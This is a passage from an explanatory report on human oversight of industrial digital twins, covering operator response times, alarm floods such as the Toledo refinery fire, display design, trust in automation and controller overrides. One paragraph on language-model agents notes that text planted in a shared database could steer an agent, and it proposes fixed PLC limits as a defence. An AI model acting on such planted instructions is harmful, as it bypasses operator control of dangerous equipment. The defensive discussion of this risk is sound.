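| The liquids are more concentrated, and the operator stops the feed from the control room | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 9 |

The operator easily meets the condition in the first situation and fails to meet it in the third. With the stuck valve, the operator meets it by one minute, but that margin is unreliable because the figures are averages and a tired operator will sometimes take longer.

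Process-safety engineers leave a margin when they rely on an operator to respond. Bridges (2017), a safety consultant, recommends in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* that the operator have no more than half of the available time to diagnose the problem, make the change and get out of danger. With 20 minutes to harm, the limit is 10. The operator in the control room needs 8 minutes, which is within the limit, but the pair dealing with the stuck valve need 15, which is not. Bridges also wants the operator's allowance to exceed 5 minutes for work done entirely from the control room and 10 minutes for work out in the plant. Together, his rules rule out relying on an operator if the process leaves less than about 10 minutes in the first case or 20 in the second. These are rules of thumb from practice, but they guard against a common failure.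 According to *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a disproportionate share of process-safety incidents involved responses that came too late or didn't go as planned.

A good forecast can give the operator more time. If the twin warned of the concentrated reaction 8 minutes before the alarm, the time to harm would rise from 9 minutes to 17, and the 8 minutes the operator needs would just fit into half of that. But a forecast based on the drifting thermometer would give no warning, so a plant that relies on the extra time has to base the forecast on other instruments.

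The same arithmetic determines when a countdown makes sense. Suppose the twin has correctly spotted the overheating and announces that it will stop the feed unless the operator objects. The operator needs 8 minutes to notice the message, check the diagnosis and press the button. In the slower reaction, an 8-minute countdown followed by 4 minutes of process response takes 12 of the 20 minutes available. In the faster one, the countdown must be shorter than 5 minutes to prevent harm, which doesn't give the operator time for a considered decision. The plant would then do better to let the twin stop the feed at once and have the operator decide when to restart it.

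### How much protection an operator's response provides

An operator who has enough time may still do the wrong thing, so safety engineers also estimate how often people fail. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event would occur without safeguards, then divide that frequency by a risk-reduction factor for each independent safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor loses its cooling once every ten years. If the operator's response reduces the risk by a factor of 10 and a separate automatic shutdown reduces it by a factor of 100, the estimate falls to one accident every 10,000 years.

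Safety assessments usually credit a person responding to an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of 10, which means the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. HSE considers this typical of a well-designed system, and says that one failure in 100 may be achievable where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, requires a plant that claims a factor above 10 to treat the whole chain of sensor, alarm, person and valve as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

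Engineers disagree on how much credit to give alarms as a layer of protection. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some practitioners give no credit, while others claim a factor of more than 10. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) questions one team's combined factor of 100, made up of 10 for a control system and 10 for the alarms displayed on it, because a person is part of the arrangement. Bridges is stricter and, with limited exceptions, does not credit both, because a control system failure could silence the alarm.

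He uses drills to check the operator's factor. Each operator practises the response to each critical alarm, perhaps once a year, until it is second nature, because in a real event there may be no time to open a procedure. The plant records how often operators succeed within the time limit. After a year or two, he would allow the plant to rely on expert judgement instead.

Drills can support a factor of 10 (less than one failure in 10 attempts) but hardly a factor of 100. A crew that failed one time in 10 would have about a 5% chance of passing 29 drills in a row, so 29 straight successes are reasonable evidence that a crew fails less often than that. Showing with the same confidence that a crew fails less than one time in 100 takes 299 successes in a row. A plant with 20 operators, each drilled once a year, would need 15 years to collect them, and the operators would mostly have known that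 a drill was coming.

Bridges does not count an operator as protection against that operator's own mistake, because the fatigue or confusion that caused it may persist. By the same reasoning, someone who has approved a digital twin's bad recommendation is poor protection against its effects. A plant that wants an independent check needs a second person or an automatic trip.

A twin's variable advice is also hard to use in responding to safety alarms. The industry guidance that HSE cites requires the written response to a safety alarm to be simple, obvious and invariant, whereas a twin is useful largely because it adapts its recommendation to the conditions. Operators can still use that advice in ordinary running, while the safety calculation is based on a fixed response that they have practised, such as stopping the feed whenever a particular alarm sounds.

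### Language-model agents in the loop

In some newer systems, a large language model turns a person's request into a machine's actions. Nordqvist describes a 2026 study in *Production & Manufacturing Research* that combined spoken or written instructions, camera vision, a shared database and a digital twin with an ABB YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot. In separate stages, the software interprets the request, defines the task, plans the motion in simulation, and only then sends the movements to the robot.

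The separation creates a good point for human approval, after the simulation and before the robot moves. A person can watch the planned movement there, which is much easier than reviewing the program behind it. The simulation can show that an arm will hit a fixture, but not that the language model selected the wrong part, because picking up the wrong part may be a safe motion. The person who made the request can best judge whether the part is the one they meant. Approval at the first stage alone would be weaker, since a correct reading of the request can still lead to a bad plan.

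Other agents change the twin instead of the machine. Gao and colleagues built agents that rebuild the model of an inspection line when production changes. These agents affect the product indirectly, through every later decision that depends on the new model. Approving each of those decisions would not make up for an unchecked rebuild, so the operator or an engineer needs to approve the switch to the new model.

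Approval also has to keep pace with agents that can generate proposals far faster than a person can assess them. If each proposal takes six minutes to check, ten an hour leave the operator no time to watch the plant. At 40 an hour, the operator has 90 seconds for each and will probably start approving most of them unread. A plant can avoid this by limiting how many proposals reach the operator, or by letting the agents make small, reversible changes without approval.

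Whatever approval process a plant adopts, the agent's commands should go through the same PLC checks as all other commands, and the agent should have no access to the trips. This matters more if the agent uses a language model, because language models take instructions in ordinary text. A note in a shared database, written by mistake or by an attacker, might influence what the agent does next, but a fixed limit in the PLC will still prevent an excessive speed or temperature.

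### When people are too slow

Some hazards develop too fast to wait for an operator's approval, so the response must be automatic. When a worker reaches into a mechanical press, a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) detects the hand and stops the press in a fraction of a second. A reactor whose pressure can burst it within a minute also needs an automatic response.

Whether a person or a machine should act depends on the time available as well as on accuracy. *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (Parasuraman and Byrne, 2002) discusses Toshiyuki Inagaki's analysis of who should act in an emergency such as an engine failure just before a plane reaches the speed at which it must take off. In an invented example, an operator makes the right choice 95% of the time when given ten minutes but 50% of the time when given one, while an automatic system is right 90% of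 the time in either case. If all mistakes are equally serious, the operator should decide when there are ten minutes and the automatic system when there is one.

Different mistakes rarely do equal harm. An unnecessary shutdown spoils product, and restarting is risky too, as the Texas City explosion showed. This is part of Bridges's case for relying on people where time allows, because an operator can recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running. A few unnecessary shutdowns are acceptable if the alternative is a burst reactor, but may not be if it is a slightly warm batch of bacteria.

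The need for speed is a good reason to automate an action, but a weak reason to let an elaborate twin control it. A trip that closes a valve at 90 °C is fast, and engineers can test it fully. A model that learns from data might act earlier and cause fewer false shutdowns, but engineers cannot test it under every condition it may meet. A plant can use both, with the twin adjusting the process early and the trip kept at its fixed limit in case the twin is wrong.

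Speed also justifies automatic control in ordinary running, where the stakes of each move are low. A predictive controller that adjusts a process once a minute makes 480 moves in an eight-hour shift, and no operator could sensibly approve them one by one. People can instead approve the limits on its moves and decide which conditions make it stop and hand back control. That handover needs care, because operators who rarely run the process by hand may lose attention and skill. The time budget also applies to the handover, since an operator who needs eight minutes to respond cannot prevent harm if the controller hands back control only two minutes before it would occur.

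## What the operator sees: displays, forecasts and alarms

An operator who takes over from a twin, or decides whether to veto it, judges the state of the process mostly from a screen. A conventional screen shows sensor readings. A twin adds forecasts, values that no sensor measured, and the simulated results of actions nobody has taken. These can help a good deal, but only if the operator can see which is which and how far to rely on each.

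### Estimates, forecasts and alternatives

The bioreactor's display might show the estimated concentration of drug next to the measured temperature. The two numbers should look different because a model and a thermometer fail in different ways and need different checks. A dashed outline or a small "est." is enough, as long as every screen in the plant uses the same mark. Shahab and colleagues ask for this consistency in the language, colour, size and position of everything on the display, and in how each object responds to the operator.

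The twin may have recalculated its estimate of the drug concentration ten seconds ago but last compared it with a laboratory sample yesterday afternoon. If the time stamp shows only the recalculation, the estimate looks more current than it is. The display can show both times on one line, for example "3.1 g/L est. 10 s ago, lab check 14 h ago".

The display should show a range around each forecast. Suppose the twin predicts that the tank will reach 38.2 °C in half an hour, the limit is 38.5 °C, and past half-hour forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the tank has about a one in six chance of passing the limit. A single line on the screen would stay below the limit, so the operator might reasonably wait. A shaded band around the line would show the risk. Engineers calculate such bands from past errors, so the band will probably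 be too narrow in conditions that the past data don't cover.

Simulated alternatives let the operator see how close a decision was, which a recommendation alone does not show. In the earlier cooling example, the twin recommended a 10% cut in the sugar feed, but a different weighting would have made it 20%. If the screen showed the predicted temperature and expected loss of product for no cut, a 10% cut and a 20% cut, the operator would see that both cuts keep the tank below 37.5 °C and that the choice between them is mostly about yield.

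### Mode confusion

The same number on a display can mean different things depending on what is controlling the equipment. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in, and therefore about what it will do and what it leaves to the operator. Shahab and colleagues link it to unclear roles and to screens that overload people with information. They also note that operators often switch between manual and automatic control during startup and shutdown, which gives them more chances to lose track of the mode.

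In the best-known example, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. French investigators could not prove what had happened in the cockpit, but they thought the crew had probably intended to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, which is much steeper.

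A twin could cause a slower version of the same mistake. Suppose the night operator puts the bioreactor's sugar feed in manual while the cooling pump is down, and forgets to switch it back. The twin keeps calculating the best feed rate, and the screen keeps showing it. The day operator reads "feed 4.0 L/h" and assumes the twin is applying that rate, but the feed is still at the night shift's 3.0 L/h. The temperature is normal, so no alarm sounds, and the cells are underfed until somebody checks the afternoon sample.

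The display should show the actual flow next to the calculated one, label the calculated one "recommended, not applied", and show who last changed the mode and when. It has to do this for each loop separately, because a twin may control the cooling but only advise on the feed. If the twin acts unless the operator vetoes it, the display also needs to show how much time is left to veto.

### Arranging the screen

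A large plant has far more values than fit on a screen, so designers arrange displays in levels. The top level gives an overview of the process, and the operator opens lower levels to see a single unit or pump. Shahab and colleagues recommend this hierarchy because it lets the operator form a general picture and then find the right detail quickly. A twin makes it harder to choose what to show on the top level, because it can estimate and forecast almost everything. The bioreactor's overview probably needs the forecast temperature and the cooling valve's position, but not every nutrient concentration the model calculates.

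Colour works as a signal only if it is rare. Shahab and colleagues advise reserving bright red and yellow for alarms. If running pumps are also red, the operator has to check each red object to find the alarm. A predicted alarm should look different from a real one, because the operator needs to check the forecast behind a predicted alarm but may need to act immediately on a real one. Because some operators are colour-blind, a shape or word should convey the same message as the colour.

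Trend displays show how a value has changed over time. A temperature of 37.4 °C needs no action if it has been steady for a day, but may need some if it was 37.0 °C ten minutes ago. Shahab and colleagues say that trends and predictive displays help operators foresee problems, but they also cite eye-tracking research in which operators struggled to monitor trends. The eye-tracking researchers took this as a sign that the operators did not fully understand the effects of their own control actions. A forecast that extends the trend line could help by showing the expected effect of an action before the process responds, though it could also discourage operators from working out the effect themselves.

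Shahab and colleagues describe an experiment with two displays of the same simulated process, which included a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point using trays stacked one above another. One display placed each value where its instrument sits in the plant, so the temperatures of the top trays appeared at the top of the drawing. The other grouped values by how operators use them and put all the tray temperatures together. Operators performed better with the second display, probably because a disturbance in a column shows up as a pattern across trays, which is easier to see when the temperatures are side by side.

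Shahab (2023), in *Enhancing Human Machine Interface design using cognitive metrics of process operators*, explains that the designers used eye tracking, rather than their own judgement, to choose the groups. They calculated an association metric to identify sources of information that people often used together, and a salience metric to identify the sources people used most. They based the new layout on these metrics.

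The review gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so the result supports grouping by use but doesn't show how much a redesign would help a plant. Similar studies have been small. Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2022), in *Operator's Eye Gaze Analytics for Evaluating Usability of Human Machine Interfaces*, had eight graduate students deal with six disturbances in a simulated ethanol plant shown across three screens. The researchers take frequent, long eye movements between two places to mean that the display puts related values too far apart.

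Eye tracking records what people look at, which may differ from what they should look at. Srinivasan and Srinivasan mention earlier findings that a poor interface can draw attention to the wrong variable, and that people who controlled a disturbance had different gaze patterns from those who failed. A layout based on everyone's gaze could therefore preserve bad habits. Basing it on the gaze of the people who succeeded, then testing it on others, would be safer.

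Grouping by location is still useful, for example when an operator has to send a colleague to a leaking valve. A plant can use the functional layout for monitoring and keep a drawing of the equipment one level down.

### Making physical limits visible

Grouping by use suits problems that operators have met before, because designers learn the groups by watching people deal with those problems. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to help with unfamiliar problems as well. It displays the constraints the process must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, so an operator can see that something breaks a constraint without having learned a rule for that fault.

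For a tank, the display might draw the inflow as a bar at the top, the outflow as a bar at the bottom, and a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and tilts when the tank is filling or emptying. The further it tilts, the faster the level is changing. At Texas City, where the crew pumped in liquid for hours and let none out, the line would have tilted sharply towards filling while the level reading beside it slowly fell. The display would have shown this without anyone having to anticipate how the level instrument would fail. After the explosion, the CSB recommended displaying the balance between inflow and outflow. A fatal fire occurred at another BP refinery seventeen years after the explosion, and the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) concluded that such a display could have helped the operators there find the source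 of an overflow.

In *The Need for a Symbiotic Interface for a Digital Twin*, Palmer, Goh and colleagues argue that ecological interface design suits digital twins because it was developed for complex systems of people and technology, which they consider twins to be. A twin consists of many models that exchange data, and the people who work with it will face events that its designers did not foresee. They also want designers to decide what information the operator needs before choosing the display technology.

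The argument is plausible, but it is based on the kind of system a twin is, not on a trial with operators. The method also requires engineers to know the constraints. They can write down the heat balance of a bioreactor, but they have no comparably firm law for how much drug the cells should make.

A digital twin can also hide a faulty level reading. Many models calculate missing flows by assuming that mass is conserved. If the displayed outflow comes from such a model, the model calculates it from the inflow and the level reading, so the three always agree, even when the level reading is wrong. The display can reveal a fault only if its flows and its level come from separate measurements.

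### How many alarms a person can handle

Alarms are meant to direct an operator's attention to the right part of the display. The basic rules in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* are that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to complete that response before the situation escalates.

Each alarm also takes time, because the operator has to go through the same steps as in the cooling failure, from noticing the problem to checking the result. The magazine Chemical Engineering describes one alarm every ten minutes as likely to be acceptable and two as the most a person can manage alongside other duties. Industry guidance uses higher thresholds after a major upset. The CSB quotes the thresholds from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), along with the common definition of an alarm flood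 as a burst of alarms that arrives faster than an operator can read and answer them.

| Alarms per operator in 10 minutes | How the guidance rates them |
|---|---|
| 1 | Likely to be acceptable in normal running |
| 2 | The most that is manageable in normal running |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood |
| 20 to 100 after an upset | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 after an upset | Excessive, and likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system |

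IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, considers an alarm flood over when fewer than five alarms arrive in ten minutes, so a flood can continue after the rate drops back to ten.

Predictive alarms can use up this allowance quickly. In February 2022, an ordinary month, the console later involved in the Toledo fire received an average of 5.65 alarms an hour, just under one every ten minutes. Suppose the plant had then added a twin that forecast 60 variables every minute and sounded an alarm whenever a forecast crossed a limit. If 0.2% of the forecasts crossed a limit wrongly and each of these set off a new alarm, then

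60 variables × 60 forecasts an hour × 0.002 = 7.2 false alarms an hour

5.65 + 7.2 = 12.85 alarms an hour

Over a 12-hour shift, the operator would get about 154 alarms instead of 68. That is nearly 13 an hour, above the manageable limit of two in ten minutes, or 12 an hour, even though the twin would be right 99.8% of the time. Checking the false alarms at two minutes each would take nearly three hours of the shift.

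Predictive alarms also add to the operator's load when a disturbance is real. A failing pump might set off eight ordinary alarms in ten minutes, which is below the flood threshold. If the twin also predicts each one a few minutes ahead, the operator may get 16 alarms.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the twin sound an alarm only after three forecasts in a row cross the limit. This shortens the warning by two minutes, and it helps less than it would if the forecasts were independent, because successive forecasts use nearly the same data and tend to be wrong together. It is often better to apply HSE's rule and ask what the operator should do when the alarm sounds. If the operator only needs to watch the temperature, the forecast should appear on the trend display without a sound. If the operator can do something useful, the predictive alarm can replace the later one unless the situation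 gets worse.

### The alarm flood at Toledo

On September 20, 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The control console for that part of the refinery, which one operator normally staffed, received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. that day. From 7 a.m. until the fire, the rate fell below ten alarms per ten minutes only twice.

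The day began with a leak and the emergency shutdown of one unit. By late afternoon the main distillation tower was unstable, and a drum that collected naphtha, a flammable liquid, was overfilling. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to send naphtha to another unit, the coker gas plant. A tower there filled up, and liquid flowed into a drum meant for fuel gas.

That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It had a high priority and its own colour, but a control-room operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17. In those seven minutes the console received 55 alarms. Workers drained the drum, and naphtha escaped onto the ground and caught fire at 6:46. One operator told the investigators that by then "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

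The alarms included the information the operators needed. The most frequent one in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the coker gas plant into the drum, which pointed to the open valve. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04, after the fire had started. An operator had also temporarily hidden, or "shelved", the two high-level alarms for the tower that was filling up. Shelving is a normal way to silence nuisance alarms, but here it removed useful information.

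The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the deaths by delaying and confusing the operators' response. It also faulted the refinery in part for not making full use of two simple techniques, deadbands and delays. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds at 80% full might not reset until the level falls to 78%, so a level hovering around 80% sets it off once instead of repeatedly. A delay makes the alarm wait a few seconds in case the value returns to normal.

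These techniques would have helped, though probably less than the CSB implies. Between 5:30 and 6:45 the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and the six most frequent sources produced 47.2% of them. If each of those six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. If all 203 sources had sounded only once, there would have been 27 every ten minutes, which EEMUA still rates as hard to cope with.

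To get below that, the control system would have to combine alarms that share a cause. A twin might do this well, since a model of how liquid moves between units could trace dozens of alarms to one open valve. But if it wrongly attributed alarms from a second fault to the same valve, it would hide that fault. The combined alarm therefore needs to list the alarms it contains, and safety-critical alarms should stay separate.

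Besides improving the alarms, the company could have installed an automatic shut-off, which would not have depended on anyone noticing the problem. Naphtha had flooded the same drum in 2019, but the company's investigation led to no engineering controls to prevent a repeat.

The refinery's usual statistics gave little warning. From January to March 2022, the console averaged between 4.85 and 8.13 alarms an hour. In its alarm standard, the ISA recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One percent of a month is 7.2 hours, which can all fall on one operator's shift. The CSB asked the ISA to add targets for the length and peak rate of individual floods. The CSB has since recorded that the refinery's new owner tracks floods daily as well as monthly.

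An alarm flood also draws operators' attention away from the rest of the display. Amazu, Demichela and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats*, tracked the eyes of eight people in a simulated plant emergency and found that they looked at the alarm box for longer than at the procedures for responding. Operators who also had a twin's forecast to read would have to divide their attention further.

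### Flat screens, augmented reality and headsets

Most control rooms use flat screens, and few alternatives work better for live supervision. An operator can compare twenty trends side by side, share the view with a colleague and use the phone without removing a head-mounted display.

Augmented reality adds text and images to a view of the real world, through glasses, a tablet or a phone. This suits people on the factory floor, who would otherwise have to walk back to a screen to see what the twin has calculated. Palmer and colleagues summarise a review of 118 publications on twins with augmented reality. The production applications include warning an operator of a hazard by sight or sound, guiding assembly, and previewing a machining operation as a dry run with real-time data. In one type of system, the operator corrects a robot's position by gesturing at its twin.

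These are mostly demonstrations of what the technology can do. The review concluded that researchers still need to find out what users need, which matters in a plant where a mistake is dangerous. If the glasses misjudge the wearer's position by half a metre, the label for one valve may appear on its neighbour. Glasses can also block part of the view, and near flammable vapours a plant can use only electronics that will not ignite them.

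Immersive displays replace the real view with a three-dimensional model, usually through a headset. They show shape and distance well, which helps an operator judge whether a robot arm will hit a fixture. They are poorly suited to monitoring a chemical process, because the operator mainly needs to follow numbers that change over time, and a tank in the model can hide the reading behind it. A headset also cuts the operator off from colleagues and other screens. The bottling test described earlier is weak evidence for three-dimensional displays, because the students had already practised on the conventional interface. The case for immersive displays is stronger in training, where nobody has to run a real plant at the same time.

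A sensible approach would be to keep flat screens in the control room and try augmented reality for particular jobs on the floor, such as finding the right valve. Both should use values from the same source and mark estimates the same way. Otherwise the person in the control room and the person at the valve may disagree about the state of the tank.

### Displays that adapt to the operator

People differ in what they need from a display, so some researchers want it to adjust to the user. Palmer and colleagues propose an interface that learns over time and adapts to the operator's skills, preferences and circumstances. Shahab and colleagues describe a system for setting up a machine in which experts type in tool codes while beginners get pictures and step-by-step instructions. Other designs respond to the operator's current task or stress level.

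Software that simplifies the screen for an overloaded operator might help, but it has to infer the overload from indirect signs, such as eye movements or response times, and may be wrong. It may then remove the value that the operator was about to check, or move it during an emergency. Experienced operators find things partly by position, and two people looking at different layouts will have trouble helping each other.

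Personal adaptation also requires personal data. Palmer and colleagues cite work on factory assistance systems that would use workers' age, eyesight and cognitive abilities. Many workers would reasonably object to their employer holding such a profile. One proposed design reduces the problem by modelling a role, such as "night-shift operator", rather than a named individual.

Shahab and colleagues write that displays which adapt in real time remain largely experimental, and that most industrial interfaces are the same for everyone. The reasons they give include the cost of design and testing, frequent software updates, customisation at each site and rigorous validation. Validation requires a drug manufacturer to show with documented tests that a system does what it should. A display with three levels of expertise, three levels of workload and four stages of production has 36 versions to test,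 and one that keeps learning from its user has no fixed list of versions. After a deviation, investigators would also have to reconstruct what that operator saw at the time.

Adapting the display to the process instead of the person avoids most of these problems. The bioreactor's screen could have one layout for filling, one for growth and one for cleaning, and the control system could silence the low-temperature alarm while the tank is empty. Everyone would see the same layout at each stage, and the plant would have three layouts to test. A beginner could press a button to open step-by-step instructions without changing the rest of the screen.

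## Whether operators believe the model: trust, explanations and overrides

Even with a clear screen, the operator has to decide whether to believe the twin. Following a wrong forecast or rejecting a correct one can ruin a batch. Much of the research on these mistakes uses terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects people's performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks remain, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

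*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable an automated system is in the case at hand. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, because the two can differ. An operator may trust a twin but work by hand because setting it up takes too long, while an overloaded colleague may follow its advice despite doubting it. They also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in a particular function. If a bioreactor's twin forecasts temperature well and drug concentration badly, an operator who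 trusts both forecasts equally will misjudge at least one of them.

A twin can deserve more trust when it gives no warning than when it gives one. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a twin tests a pump every hour, and the pump starts to fail in one hour out of 500. The twin catches 95% of failures but also gives a false warning in 2% of healthy hours. In 10,000 hours there will be 20 failures and 9,980 healthy hours, so the twin will give 19 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. Only about 9% of its warnings are real, but when it gives no warning, it is wrong about once in 9,800 hours. An operator is right to doubt the warnings, but ignoring them would mean missing 19 failures, so the sensible response to each one is a quick check.

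### Why a predictive controller's moves look wrong

Process plants have decades of experience with operators not using model predictive control, the method described earlier that tries out its moves on a model first. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) uses part of a paper machine to show why these moves can look wrong. Steam dries the paper in two sections, and sensors measure its moisture partway along and at the end. In the example, a disturbance leaves the paper too wet at both points.

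If each section has its own control loop, the first loop brings its moisture back to target, but the second raises its steam pressure to the limit and the finished paper is still too wet. A predictive controller handles both sections together. When the second section reaches its limit, the controller dries the paper more than necessary in the first, leaving less water for the second to remove.

Suppose the separate loops leave the finished paper 1 percentage point too wet, and every point of extra drying in the first section takes a point off the final moisture. If the controller adds up the squared errors, as in the earlier formula, the two approaches compare as follows:

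separate loops: 0² + 1² = 1

predictive controller: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5

The controller has halved the penalty, but the operator sees moisture half a point below target when it could have been on target. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted. Forbes and colleagues say that some operators understand the trade-off immediately but many do not, and that larger systems are much harder to follow. If staff remove a variable from a large controller, for example because its sensor has failed, the controller may start moving other settings unexpectedly.

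Operators who don't understand the controller may turn it off after every puzzling move, sometimes for the rest of the shift. Forbes and colleagues also describe the opposite reaction to poor understanding, in which the operator leaves everything to the controller and blames it for every problem.

They recommend showing operators where the controller expects to take the process and which limits are keeping a variable from reaching its target. In the paper machine, the words "second section: steam at maximum" beside the low moisture reading would explain most of what happened. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) studied what operators of predictive controllers need to do and found that the usual displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support this work well. Guerlain and colleagues designed a replacement to make the controller easier to monitor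 and adjust.

Some engineers also choose a simpler model for the controller. Forbes and colleagues describe a common form with only three parameters for each relationship: how far the process moves, how long it takes to start moving, and how quickly it then responds. This model fits the plant slightly less well, but people who are not control experts can see whether its values are plausible.

### How often operators switch it off, and when they are right

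Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) note that few studies have measured the difficulties operators have with model predictive controllers. To study the problem, they built a simulation of a plant with two reactors and a separator. It records every keystroke and mouse movement. Most of the field evidence comes from engineers who install and repair the controllers.

The Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites two surveys of the share of time that advanced controllers were running. The average was 86% at Shell and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. At 77%, a controller is off for 84 days a year. These figures are twenty years old. They also include stoppages for every reason, such as a failed analyser, so they do not show how much of the lost time was due to distrust.

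Operators can also reject a controller without switching it off, by tightening its limits, and it still counts as running in the statistics. Howard Boder, an engineer who runs a control consultancy, describes in *Switching off* a visit to an oil refinery whose optimiser had been off for a long time. The operators had gradually narrowed the limits within which the controllers beneath it could work, until there was almost no room left for optimisation. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

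Low use is not inevitable. A 2012 lecture from Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, sets a goal of keeping a predictive controller in service at least 99% of the time during normal operation, which follows control-room training. Poor maintenance can undo progress towards that goal. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Making APC Work*, neglected controllers get a reputation for not working, which is hard to change.

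Many operators who switch a controller off have good reasons. Boder mentions controllers that lack a limit the operators care about, models that no longer fit because the plant runs at a different rate, and shifts that missed the training. He thinks it quite reasonable for untrained operators to switch off something they don't understand. He also knows operators who prefer to run the unit themselves, which is a much weaker reason if the controller runs it better.

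Operators are most clearly justified in turning automation off in abnormal situations. For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and spent over a week on formal observation. They found that staff typically turned advanced control off when something went wrong, because it could only run everything or nothing and its assumptions soon stopped holding. By then the controller had often pushed the plant close to its limits, where profits are highest, so the operator took over with little margin for error. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this is arguably abuse of automation by its designers, who left operators no way to keep the useful part running.

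Krebsbach and Musliner also studied an incident in which the official procedure required the operator to enter a false target temperature into a controller. In a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, a simple control loop responded to a falling temperature by adding hot catalyst. This worked as long as the air supply was steady. When a blower failed, the unit lost half its air and the temperature fell, but adding more catalyst would have cooled it further. The operator had no way to enter the loss of air into the control loop, so the procedure was to set an abnormally low target temperature, which stopped the loop from adding catalyst.

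A log of that incident would show an operator entering a target nobody wanted, and an engineer who saw only the log might call it an error. To count an override as disuse, the plant needs evidence that the automation was right at the time. It could ask operators to record a brief reason for each override, then have an engineer compare that reason with later measurements.

Some plants try to prevent bad overrides by locking the controller's limits. Boder describes sites where operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a few essential limits. This stops them from gradually tightening the other limits, and it forces engineers to deal with a controller that operators keep switching off. But it brings back the all-or-nothing choice that Krebsbach and Musliner criticised. Leaving the limits adjustable and alerting an engineer when they become tight seems better, because the operator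 can restrict one doubtful move without losing the rest.

### Heatmaps on a factory inspection line

If operators reject advice because they don't understand it, explanations should help. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The task was product inspection, which is simpler than supervising a process, but the participants were factory staff averaging almost 14 years' experience. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and rules for excluding participants in advance.

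Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the AI suspected a defect. After exclusions, mostly of people who ran out of time, 9,600 judgements from 48 workers remained.

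| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and defective boards, so a worker who approves everything can't score well just because most boards are good. By these figures, the average worker without heatmaps missed five defective boards and rejected eight good ones. With heatmaps, the average worker missed two and wrongly rejected fewer than one. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, while 73% of those with heatmaps did better.

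This is good evidence that heatmaps improved inspection, but the evidence that they helped workers overrule wrong predictions is much weaker. The AI's published success rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 images, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Workers with heatmaps therefore overruled about 126 of 130 wrong predictions, compared with about 95 of 110 for workers without them. All the workers saw the same five errors, and other errors might have been harder to spot.

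In the team's second experiment, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, again with either the AI's score alone or a score and a heatmap. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. The group with heatmaps still did better overall because they followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%), and the AI was usually right.

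The heatmaps may have helped mainly by showing people where to look, which is useful as long as they highlight the right place. Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit by comparing the explanation with what they knew about the product. But when the team repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, who had no such knowledge, balanced accuracy still rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

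### When the highlight is in the wrong place

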